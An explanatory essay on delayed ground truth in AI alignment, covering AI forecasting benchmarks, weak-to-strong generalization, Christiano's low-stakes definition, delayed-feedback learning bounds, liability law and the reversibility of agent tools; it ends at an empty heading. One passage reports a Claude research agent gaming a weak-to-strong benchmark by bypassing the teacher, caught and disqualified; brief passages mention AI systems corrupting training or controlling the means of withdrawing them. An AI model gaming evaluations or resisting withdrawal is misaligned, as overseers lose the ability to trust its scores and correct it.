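# Delayed ground truth and the harms that arrive before it

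## How later results are used to check AI work nobody could judge at the time

Delayed ground truth is evidence that settles whether an AI system's output was right but arrives only after people have used the output. It is common in ordinary machine learning. A bank learns that a loan was bad months after granting it, and a card company confirms a fraud after the customer's dispute is resolved. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists both as examples of verification latency, along with diagnoses that wait on laboratory results. Late evidence also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because AI systems now produce work that no person can judge on delivery. For some of that work, the later result is the only independent check. How much protection it gives depends on what can go wrong before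 it arrives.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a forecasting system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as the common cold would halve in the United States by 2040. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had just started a project to end such infections. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated 5 to 10%. Alexander remarks that the proper test would be to wait until 2040 and see.

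The agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who draw on the same published evidence can share the same mistake. There is also no clearly better judge. When Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters in *ForecastBench* on questions that had no answer yet, expert humans comfortably beat the best language model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. In the newest head-to-head comparison, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). When experts and models perform this similarly, an expert's disagreement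 with a model is little reason to think the model is wrong.

### Why supervision runs into such tasks

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and then training the model towards what the raters approve. This works where raters can tell good outputs from bad. In the stock example of where it fails, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, and no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways around this problem, starts from the observation that human evaluation also cannot keep pace with the volume of output models now generate in training. When tasks are near or above expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's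 help to find the errors.

Weak-to-strong generalization is one proposed solution. A developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hopes that the model's answers will be better than the labels. This is plausible because a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned something about whether code does what its user asked, so the labels may only need to draw out what it has already learned. But the model could equally learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

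Nobody could test this with human supervisors and superhuman models in 2023, so Burns and colleagues let a small model play the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and used its predictions, errors included, as labels for a much larger one. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, as a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

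PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The simplest version of the method achieved roughly that on language tasks when a GPT-2-level supervisor trained GPT-4. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the PGR to nearly 0.8. The method did much worse at predicting which chat answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

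In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude. On a dataset of chat preferences, with two small open models as teacher and student, two human researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method also carried over to mathematics (0.94) and partly to code (0.47), but gave no statistically significant gain in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training.

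All of these scores require correct labels, both to measure the student's performance and to set the ceiling in the formula. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that such labels will not exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) makes the same point about verifying the method. Collecting more unlabelled examples would not solve the problem, at least for a simple family of linear learners, where *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) finds that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal how much a weak supervisor's labels are worth to the student. Scores can also mislead when correct labels do exist. One of the Claude agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model to pick it, bypassing the teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. A developer who applies weak-to-strong training to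 work humans cannot judge may well get a model that is right where its labels were wrong, but would be unable to confirm this with a score.

### Letting events do the grading

Later results seem to offer a way to check work that nobody could judge at the time. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model directly on such results. The model sees only news published up to time *t* and states a probability that some event will happen. A second model, which has access to later news but never sees the forecast, determines whether the event happened by a later time *s*, so no person grades the forecasts. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what occurred, which penalizes confident errors heavily.

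The training improved the forecasts of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Forecast accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model scored 0.247 before training, barely better than always answering 50%. After training on 5,120 other questions, it scored 0.179. A model from the same family, seven times its size but without this training, scored 0.211.

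This is good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes without a human judge, but weaker evidence about live use. Turtel and colleagues trained on events that were already over, so the training involved no wait, and nobody had acted on the forecasts in the meantime. With a deployed system, there is a wait between *t* and *s*, and users act on the system's output during it.

### Four terms and a timeline

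*Ground truth* is the fact that settles whether a judgment or an action was right. A single outcome rarely settles this for a forecast. If infections halve by 2040, that will not refute the 7% forecast, since things with a 7% chance do happen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with a die: 1/6 is the correct probability of rolling a six, yet no single roll gives that forecast the best possible score. The Brier scores of the two AI forecasts in Alexander's case will be 0.005 and 0.008 if infections do not halve, and 0.865 and 0.832 if they do. Either result would provide very little evidence about which system is the better forecaster. As *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes, a lucky guess can come out right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Forecasters can be compared on a record over many questions,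 because the Brier score is lowest on average for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Building such a record takes additional time. On ForecastBench, a new system waits 50 days before it enters the main ranking.

Sometimes later results never show whether the AI was right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) gives the example of a model that flags a patient as high-risk, after which doctors intervene and the adverse event does not occur. The intervention may have prevented the event, or the model may have been wrong, and nobody will find out which. Similarly, a lender does not see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

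*Feedback delay* is the time between an action and the arrival of its result, or the number of further decisions made in between. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines a label's delay as the time the label arrives minus the time the example arrived, and treats the delay as infinite if the label never arrives. Delays for forecasting questions vary widely. Karger and colleagues, for instance, ask whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% for eight dates between a week and ten years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and Sudhir released a benchmark that resolves in 2028.

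The delay lasts until someone obtains the result, which can be well after the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on questions due to resolve the next day. Over five days of observation, about 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the delay the "blind period" and estimates that it lasts days to months in fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk assessment.

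*Response time* is the time between a result arriving and a correction taking effect. Solozobov distinguishes it from the labelling delay, noting that regulated financial institutions put software through strict quality assurance and manual validation, so a corrected model reaches customers some time after the evidence against the old one arrives.

*Time to lasting harm* is the time from an action until nobody can stop or undo its harm any longer.

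In a hypothetical case, an AI system recommends a new drug for a chronic disease, and no doctor can yet say whether the advice is sound. The drug slowly damages the kidneys, and the damage heals if the patient stops taking it within six months but is permanent after that. Follow-up results arrive at twelve months, and hospitals need another two months to change their prescribing.

```
action                  harm lasting            result  correction
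0                       6                       12      14 months
|-----------------------|-----------------------|-------|
|===============================================|  feedback delay (D)


|=======|  response time (R)
|=======================|  time to lasting harm (H)
```

The result can help this patient only if D + R is less than H. Here D + R is fourteen months and H is six, so the result comes too late. It can still help a patient who starts the drug in month ten, because the correction comes in month fourteen and the damage would not become permanent until month sixteen. The correction comes in time only for patients who start after month eight.

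### The argument

The case against relying on late evidence is short:

1. Late evidence protects against a harm only through what someone does differently because of it.
2. Some harms are complete, or out of control, before the evidence can have that effect.
3. So against those harms late evidence gives no protection, however accurate it is.

Here, "protect" means to prevent, stop or undo a harm. The result in the kidney case may still be useful for other reasons, such as working out who was at fault. The argument holds even if the follow-up study is flawless. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject premise 1 or premise 2. Premise 2 covers only some harms. It leaves open how many of the tasks people give to AI systems carry those harms, and it does not apply to low-stakes settings, where no small set of decisions matters much and only average behaviour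 over a long period counts.

Four conditions give the argument force, and they bear on different parts of it. Irreversibility supports premise 2. A harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state with the means available, and H ends only because the harm is irreversible. If doctors could always repair the kidneys, a correction in month fourteen would still be in time, although the patient would have been ill for longer. Speed also supports premise 2, because it can make H so short that even a prompt result and a quick response come too late.

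Compounding harm grows in proportion to its current size until something stops it. The words "out of control" in premise 2 refer to this kind of harm. When the result arrives, the harm may be far from complete but already too big to stop with the available means. In that case, H ended when the harm outgrew those means.

Wide deployment is mainly relevant to premise 1. Evidence can change only decisions that people have not yet made or can still correct, and a widely used system has already made many by the time its first results come in. In the kidney case, the date is month eight whether one clinic prescribes the drug or ten thousand do, but more patients will have started the drug by then if more clinics prescribe it. Wide deployment can also support premise 2, when each harm could be repaired by itself but all of them together are more than anyone can repair.

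## When late evidence is enough

The argument against relying on late evidence does not apply to low-stakes settings. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, defined such settings mathematically. An operator can use this definition to estimate the expected loss while waiting for results and compare it with everything at stake.

Suppose an AI system chooses a fertilizer for one field after another. Nobody can tell whether a choice was right until the harvest, and by then the system will have chosen for many more fields. A wrong choice costs a farmer some money. If the system learns from the harvests, better choices later may justify the early losses.

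### Christiano's definition

In a low-stakes setting, only average behaviour over a long period counts. Christiano specifies that this period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The formal definition has four parts:

- The system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. The horizon T is the number of decisions it makes.
- U[t](y) is the utility people can expect if the system outputs y at step t and then makes every later decision as an aligned system would.
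- ρ is a bound on what one decision can cost: U[t](y) − U[t](y′) never exceeds ρ, whichever two outputs y and y′ are compared.
- k is the latency. The developer can train the system on all data up to step t before it has to make decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor". The examples below ignore that factor.

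U[t] includes everything that follows from an output, so ρ must cover lasting consequences as well as immediate ones. An output that lets a system tamper with its own training might make ρ enormous even if it takes only a second to produce. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

Defining utility this way also lets the losses add up without overlap. If aligned decisions throughout would yield a utility of 100, a first decision that loses 3 lowers the best outcome still possible to 97, and a later decision that loses 5 lowers it to 92. The total shortfall is 3 + 5 = 8. Learning theorists call this total *regret*, the shortfall of a learner against a reference policy over all its decisions. When regret over T decisions grows only with √T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T increases.

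For the fields, suppose a wrong choice costs at most $100 (ρ = 100) and each harvest first influences the choice made 90 fields later (k = 90). Over 10,000 fields, the bound is 100 × 90 × √10,000 = $900,000, only slightly below the maximum possible loss of 100 × 10,000 = $1,000,000. Over a million fields, the bound is $9 million out of a possible $100 million. For T fields, the bound as a share of the maximum loss is k/√T, which falls from 90% to 9% in this example and would reach 1% at 81 million fields. If the delay doubles, the number of fields has to quadruple to keep the share the same.

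ρ drops out of that share only because the total at stake in the example is ρT. Often the total is fixed, like the wealth of one farm or the lives in one city. If a single decision can destroy all of it, ρ equals the total, and ρk√T is at least as large for any number of decisions. The bound then permits the loss of everything.

### Why unfamiliar inputs matter less

In a low-stakes setting, developers do not have to test a system beforehand on every kind of input it will meet. They normally worry about inputs that differ from the training data. For example, a fertilizer model trained on clay soils may give bad advice on sand, and its developers cannot test it on every soil before it is used. But when stakes are low, each bad choice does at most ρ harm. After k decisions, the first harvests from sand enter the training data, and the system begins to improve on sandy fields. The same thing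 happens if peat comes next.

In an interview with Daniel Filan in December 2021, Christiano described this as constantly retraining the system while it acts. The system can do bad things for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but the developer eventually trains it on that data. The remaining problem is scoring outcomes well, which alignment researchers call outer alignment. Christiano said he was setting aside high-stakes decisions and "fast acting catastrophes" to work on that problem first.

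### How much a delay costs

Christiano worked through the case k = 1, in which each result arrives before the next decision, and expected longer latencies to be basically the same. Research on delayed feedback gives a tighter bound, with √(kT) in place of k√T. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, trace the idea to a 2002 paper by Weinberger and Ordentlich. If results take 90 steps to become usable, 90 learners take turns. One learner decides for fields 1, 91, 181 and so on, and the next for fields 2, 92, 182. By the time a learner's turn comes round, the result of its previous choice has arrived, so no learner faces a delay. Each makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about ρ√(T/k), so the total for all k learners is about k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT).

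| Fields (T) | Total at stake | Christiano's target, ρk√T | Delayed-feedback bound, ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 million | $900,000 (90%) | $95,000 (9.5%) |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | $9 million (9%) | $949,000 (0.9%) |

The better figures depend on certain conditions. Weinberger and Ordentlich assumed a fixed, known delay and a learner that eventually finds out how every option would have done, so the farmer would need test strips of each fertilizer beside each field. Under those conditions, the method is the best possible against a worst-case sequence of outcomes. Joulani and colleagues extended the bound to varying delays and to learners that see less, such as only the harvest from the fertilizer they chose, but did not know whether a better method exists for such learners.

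Delay does much less harm when outcomes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds only a fixed amount to the regret. Suppose one of two fertilizers is better by at most $100 per field on average. A latency of 90 corresponds to a delay of 89 in their notation, where an immediate result has a delay of zero. The extra loss is then at most 89 × $100 = $8,900, whether the system serves ten thousand fields or a million. The learner may persist with a bad choice while it waits for the first harvests, but that loss occurs only once.

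An operator can therefore wait quite a long time for results if the future closely resembles the past. But if conditions keep changing, each result is partly out of date when it arrives, and a longer delay increases the losses incurred while learning.

### What the bounds assume

All of these results depend on a limit on the loss from any one decision, and their measure of success is a low average loss. A low average is not enough where one mistake is final, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets the stricter goal of total regret going to zero.

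The decisions also have to be numerous and similar. A system that makes only 40 decisions with a latency of 90 decisions will finish before its first result arrives. Similarity matters because the usual bounds compare the learner with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If no single strategy would have served all the fields well, a learner can come close to the best one and still perform poorly.

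The standard proof also requires convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Neural network losses are not convex, so the low-stakes bound is unproven for them, though there are good reasons to expect it. Christiano acknowledges this gap but expects a similar bound to hold in practice. He argues that if training fails to find the best solution, this should hamper aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He called the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this view and said he would revise it if new evidence contradicted it.

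Finally, the results have to arrive. If a fixed share of them never does, the bound that Joulani and colleagues prove grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees any improvement in the average. A learner could skip the missing cases, as the FutureWorld system did. This is reasonable if results go missing at random but risky if they go missing because of what the system did.

### When the action hides its own result

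Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Doctors treat all 100, and 10 deteriorate. Perhaps all 100 were in danger and the treatment saved 90 of them, or perhaps only 10 were ever in danger and the treatment did nothing. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, and waiting longer would not help tell them apart.

Retraining on these records could harm patients. If the model was right, the records now contain 90 high-risk patients who stayed well, and a developer who treats those outcomes as ground truth will teach the next version that such patients are safe. That version will flag fewer of them, doctors will treat fewer, and more will deteriorate. The following round of data would reveal the mistake, but only because those patients had deteriorated.

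Christiano's definition avoids the problem by assuming that the system sometimes acts at random, so that people can see what different outputs lead to. This is the standard way to recover hidden results, and it does the least harm where the stakes are already low. The hospital could do it by leaving a random 10 of the 100 flagged patients untreated. If the model was right about everyone, all 10 will deteriorate. If only a tenth of the flagged patients were in danger, about one will. Ten patients would be enough to distinguish these two extreme cases, but if the model was right, treatment would have prevented about nine of the deteriorations. That may be acceptable for mild headaches but not for strokes. A lender can usually afford to lend to a few rejected applicants at random because it only stands to lose money.

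An action can also affect how long its result takes to arrive. A drug that postpones heart attacks from the first year to the sixth will appear to prevent them in a two-year study. The worst-case theorem of Joulani and colleagues does not cover such cases, because it assumes that delays do not depend on the learner's choices.

### Small losses that nobody notices

Christiano's argument that retraining suffices starts from a perfect objective, one that can calculate U[t](y) exactly. He concedes that nobody can calculate it exactly, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that people get no feedback on for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time, rather than in every possible course of events.

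This concession matters a great deal for work that nobody can judge when it is delivered. In the definition, k covers the time needed to collect data and retrain. If the developer wants to train on the ground truth rather than an estimate of it, k must also include every decision made while waiting for that truth. In the drug example, k is the number of decisions made during D + R. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day with a one-year wait has a k of 365,000, even if retraining takes only an afternoon. The developer could reduce k by using estimates to score outputs earlier, but the bound would then be only as good as the estimates.

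Christiano also warns that low stakes in each decision do not make the whole situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause huge trouble there if people cannot understand what the systems are doing, because things could get worse gradually. This is compatible with the bound, which limits only the losses that the objective measures. If each decision does $1 of damage that the objective does not measure, a million decisions do $1 million of damage and retraining corrects none of it. If the damaging outputs score well, retraining will make them more common.

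Readers raised several objections to the definition. One thought it would be equally clean to start by assuming that the AI system is trying to optimize the true reward. Christiano replied that this assumption has no clear meaning once an unfamiliar input allows several reasonable readings of that reward. The reader came to agree that the low-stakes assumption is harder to exploit unfairly because it concerns the problem the system faces, not the system itself. Christiano granted that some cheating is still possible, because U depends on how the developer trains the system. A training method could itself raise the stakes, and a developer who uses such a method gets no exemption under the definition.

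Another reader worried that researchers who assume low stakes might come to favour such methods. The same reader pointed out that if the model never has to generalize far from its training data, the training signal must instead score new kinds of output correctly. This is a serious difficulty when people provide the scores, but less so when events do, since a harvest measures yield on sandy soil as well as on clay. Late evidence is therefore most useful for the part of the problem that Christiano's definition leaves open, provided the result measures what people care about, including harms that crop yield doesn't capture, such as the slow poisoning of a river.

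### Retraining, withdrawal and compensation

Retraining is one of four ways late evidence can protect people. It protects those affected by later decisions, but only if the conditions above are met, including that the results are informative enough to show what the system should have done.

Withdrawal requires less information. A hospital can stop prescribing a drug once it knows that the drug damages kidneys, even if it doesn't know what to prescribe instead. For patients already taking the drug, D + R must still be less than H. Someone must also be able to withdraw the system. Christiano, in the interview with Filan, gave two reasons why this could be difficult once AI systems do most of the thinking in an economy. There may be no comparably efficient way to get the work done, so anyone who stops using the systems would fall behind. And by the time people discover that things have gone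 badly, the systems may control the means of handing the work to someone else. The first problem is already familiar from ordinary technology. The second requires far more capable and badly misaligned systems, and it would make the decision to delegate irreversible.

Compensation leaves the harm in place but can make up for it to the satisfaction of those affected. It doesn't have to meet the deadline D + R < H, because a farmer can accept money for a failed crop long after the harvest. But it works only for harms that money can make up for. Market prices give a fair measure of a lost crop, but nothing can replace a family portrait, let alone a child. The victim must also still be there to receive the money, and someone must be able to pay it.

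Courts are an expensive way to deliver compensation. In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. He argues that ordinary insurance would be cheaper if compensation were the only aim. Insurance also needs less evidence, since an insurer can pay for a failed crop without establishing whether an AI system's advice caused the failure. Shavell bases the case for liability largely on the incentive it gives people to avoid causing harm.

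### Deterrence

That incentive challenges the argument against late evidence. A developer who expects an investigation in five years may test a system more thoroughly today. According to premise 1, late evidence protects only through what someone does differently because of it. If this covers only evidence that has already arrived, deterrence makes the premise false. If it also covers evidence that people expect, the premise can still be true, but the conclusion no longer follows for every harm in premise 2, because the expectation can change behaviour before the harm occurs. Late evidence can therefore, in principle, protect even against irreversible harm, and the argument needs an exception for harms that someone avoids causing because they expect a later check.

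How large the exception is depends on how strongly people respond to the expected check. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a precise answer for liability. A party spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. Society would like the party to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

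But a party facing only the threat of a lawsuit minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the probability of a suit if harm occurs, and y is the party's assets. The two expressions match for certain only if q = 1 and y is at least h. Otherwise the party takes too little care.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying, and a developer who is sure to be sued and can pay in full will buy it. If the chance of a suit is only one half, the precaution saves the developer $2.5 million. If a suit is certain but the developer has only $40 million, it saves $2 million. Both savings are less than the precaution's price, so either problem alone is enough to defeat deterrence.

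Long delays weaken it mainly through q. Shavell notes that victims may not sue when harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source, as with many health and environmental risks. Tracing harm tends to get harder with time. In *Manville: The Bankruptcy of Product Liability Law* (1982), an article on the failure of an asbestos maker, the legal scholar Richard Epstein wrote that illness appears at least twenty years after a person first inhales asbestos, and often thirty or forty. By Epstein's account, the companies visibly responded only after victims had sued. Statutes of repose, which bar claims a fixed time after a product's sale, can also expire before anyone can detect the illness. By then the firm may no longer exist, and the managers who made the decision may have retired or died. Even a certain penalty deters less when it is distant. A firm that discounts future costs at 5% a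 year will treat $100 million payable in thirty years like $23 million today.

An AI system cannot itself be made to pay for harm, because tort law treats it as an object. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that tort litigation over AI runs most smoothly when courts can trace each harm directly to someone responsible. The people behind the system may have too little money to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that start-ups selling AI legal services can face liability far greater than their assets, and that the cost of proving individual claims against them is often prohibitive. Large firms can also be unable to pay if the possible harm is large enough. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell describes a utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it could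 never lose more than it owns.

Some remedies conflict with each other. Shavell explains that a court can make up for a low chance of suit by raising damages to h/q. But higher damages are more likely to exceed the developer's assets. In the example with q = ½, damages of $200 million would restore the full $5 million incentive only for a developer with at least $200 million to lose.

Compulsory insurance is more promising for poor firms. At fair prices, the developer with $40 million would pay $10 million for full cover without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the $3 million precaution would be worth buying. Few such firms would buy this cover voluntarily. Shavell calculates that a party with $30,000 that insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses it would never have had to bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues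 for a mandate, and cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms unable to pay do behave differently. But an insurer has to set the premium before the harm occurs, so it must already know that the precaution halves the risk. That is hard to know about a new kind of AI work with no record of results.

The developer also needs to know the risks. In Shavell's basic model, the parties know the risks they create, and liability leaves decisions about care to the people who understand those risks best. This advantage is much smaller when nobody can judge an AI system's output. A developer who underestimates the risk will take too little care even if the penalty is certain and the developer can afford to pay it. Deterrence can still lead such a developer to run more tests, release the system to fewer users or not release it at all, but it doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong.

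Penalties may fail altogether for the largest harms. A LawAI commentary observes that the award might bankrupt the firm, or the disaster might leave no functioning legal system to enforce the award. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for damage beyond what one of them can pay. This would make more assets available for damages and give the companies a reason to monitor each other, but it would not help if the courts had collapsed. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints as well as liability. Safety rules do not depend on a firm's assets or on a later lawsuit, but a regulator has to write them using an estimate of the risk, before the outcome is known.

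The LawAI commentary suggests a way to keep using late evidence. When an AI system causes a harm small enough to pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The firm would then be penalised while it and the courts still exist. Critics reply that such damages would be legally unprecedented and that courts might struggle to estimate how closely a small accident is related to a disaster. Companies could also learn to prevent the small accidents that trigger penalties without doing much to prevent disasters. A defence of the proposal accepts this last danger and would make damages depend heavily on how much the precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. Courts would have to judge this without ever having seen the large harm.

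## Irreversible harm, and why trial and error fails where one mistake is final

Late evidence is least useful against irreversible harm. Irreversibility is distinct from severity, since many irreversible harms are trivial and companies recover from some extremely expensive mistakes. Trial and error can still work after a long run of expensive mistakes, but it fails when a single mistake destroys everything the learner was trying to protect.

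### Four borderline cases

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer list. If the company has a backup, it can restore the list with a few hours of work. But if it keeps backups for 30 days and notices the loss after 60, the deletion is irreversible. The time to lasting harm (H) is then how long the company keeps its backups.

It can be harder to tell whether a refund compensates for a missed operation. If a scheduling system cancels a knee operation by mistake and the surgeon operates a week later, a refund and an apology may satisfy the patient, in which case the harm was compensable. If the patient had a tumour that spread during the delay, the same refund returns the money but does not make good the harm. Whether a harm is compensable depends on the people it affects, and whoever caused it may consider the matter closed too soon.

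Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it, so sending a colleague the wrong time for lunch is irreversible in the same sense as revealing a protected witness's address. An operator who knows only that an action is irreversible therefore knows very little about how bad it would be.

A death is irreversible, and money can compensate only the survivors. Whether it is also a catastrophe, a harm so large that no later good performance makes up for it, depends on what people count. A hospital that loses a patient to a bad dosing recommendation can change the dose and save later patients, and medicine has learned a good deal this way. Someone who adds up lives across the hospital will see a grave loss that later successes can make up for. But the patient who died can't benefit from those successes, and many people would deny that lives saved afterwards could make up for the one lost.

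### How reversible are an AI agent's actions?

AI agents now edit files, send messages and make payments, so their developers need to know which of these actions anyone can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
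- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the requirement for a record without meeting either of the other two. A public message that someone has already read fails the last requirement, no matter how good the backup is.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. They applied this classification to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

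| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing in the outside world | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three requirements | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
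| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorization | 115 (21.5%) |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. These figures count available tools, so they do not show how often agents take irreversible actions. The classes also leave out severity. Under R2, whoever the agent acts for decides what counts as an acceptable equivalent, so a hospital could put the cancelled operation in R2 even if the patient disagrees.

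The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings that resulted, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Because the only reviewer was also an author, the review cannot establish how accurate the registry is, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that it does. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts in R1, but the reviewer gave only two tools that rating. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. If the reviewer's assumptions are closer to the truth, the registry understates how hard agents' actions are to undo.

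The same action can also be reversible in one program and irreversible in another. In tests of three browsers, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from a richer editor. A developer therefore cannot tell from the name "close tab" whether an agent's action will erase someone's unsaved work.

### Undoing a mistake can destroy later work

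Even a perfect backup may be of little use by the time a late result arrives. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to a text file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the edit. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, then removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both had changed the same line, this method stopped and left the file unchanged.

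An agent created a table in a database, someone added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a check that only compared the database with its starting state.

These were small, artificial tests in which the writers took turns, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The problem is likely to get worse as feedback takes longer, because people have more time to build on a mistake. If a company learns after an hour that an agent altered its price list, it can restore the old list. After a year, it may have signed thousands of contracts at the new prices. H can therefore run out even when the original damage never grows, because undoing it would destroy too much else.

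### Why one step can matter more than the average

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes: idempotent (their term for actions such as reading a file, which leave the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They summarize a task in one number:

reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

If R0 and R1 count as the first two classes, the ratio for the whole registry is 364/536, or 68%. But the two schemes disagree about some actions. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4. Their stricter label is more suitable when results come late. A correction sent a minute later may arrive before anyone acts on the email, but one sent a year later probably won't.

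The ratio is easy to compute before an agent starts work, but it can be high even when one of the tools can do severe harm. A task with nine tools that read records and one that irrevocably transfers a pension fund has a ratio of 0.9. Zhai and colleagues also show that an agent that takes *n* actions will take, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* that are hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses such tools at least in proportion to their share of the list. An agent that reads records a thousand times and makes one transfer would not meet that condition.

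Their other main result, which is nearly true by definition, is that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what its user wants, no better planner or model can fully satisfy the user. The practical remedy is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. For instance, a bank that holds a transfer for 30 days can still stop it if a result that arrives within that time reveals a problem.

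*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a plan by its least reversible step, so the pension transfer would reduce the whole plan's score to zero. Before the agent takes an action, the system looks for a way to undo it, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the undo sequence is only a hypothesis. Blocking actions can also lower task performance. In customer-service simulations, average task scores rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger models often did worse. These scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the system prevented.

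### Heaven or Hell

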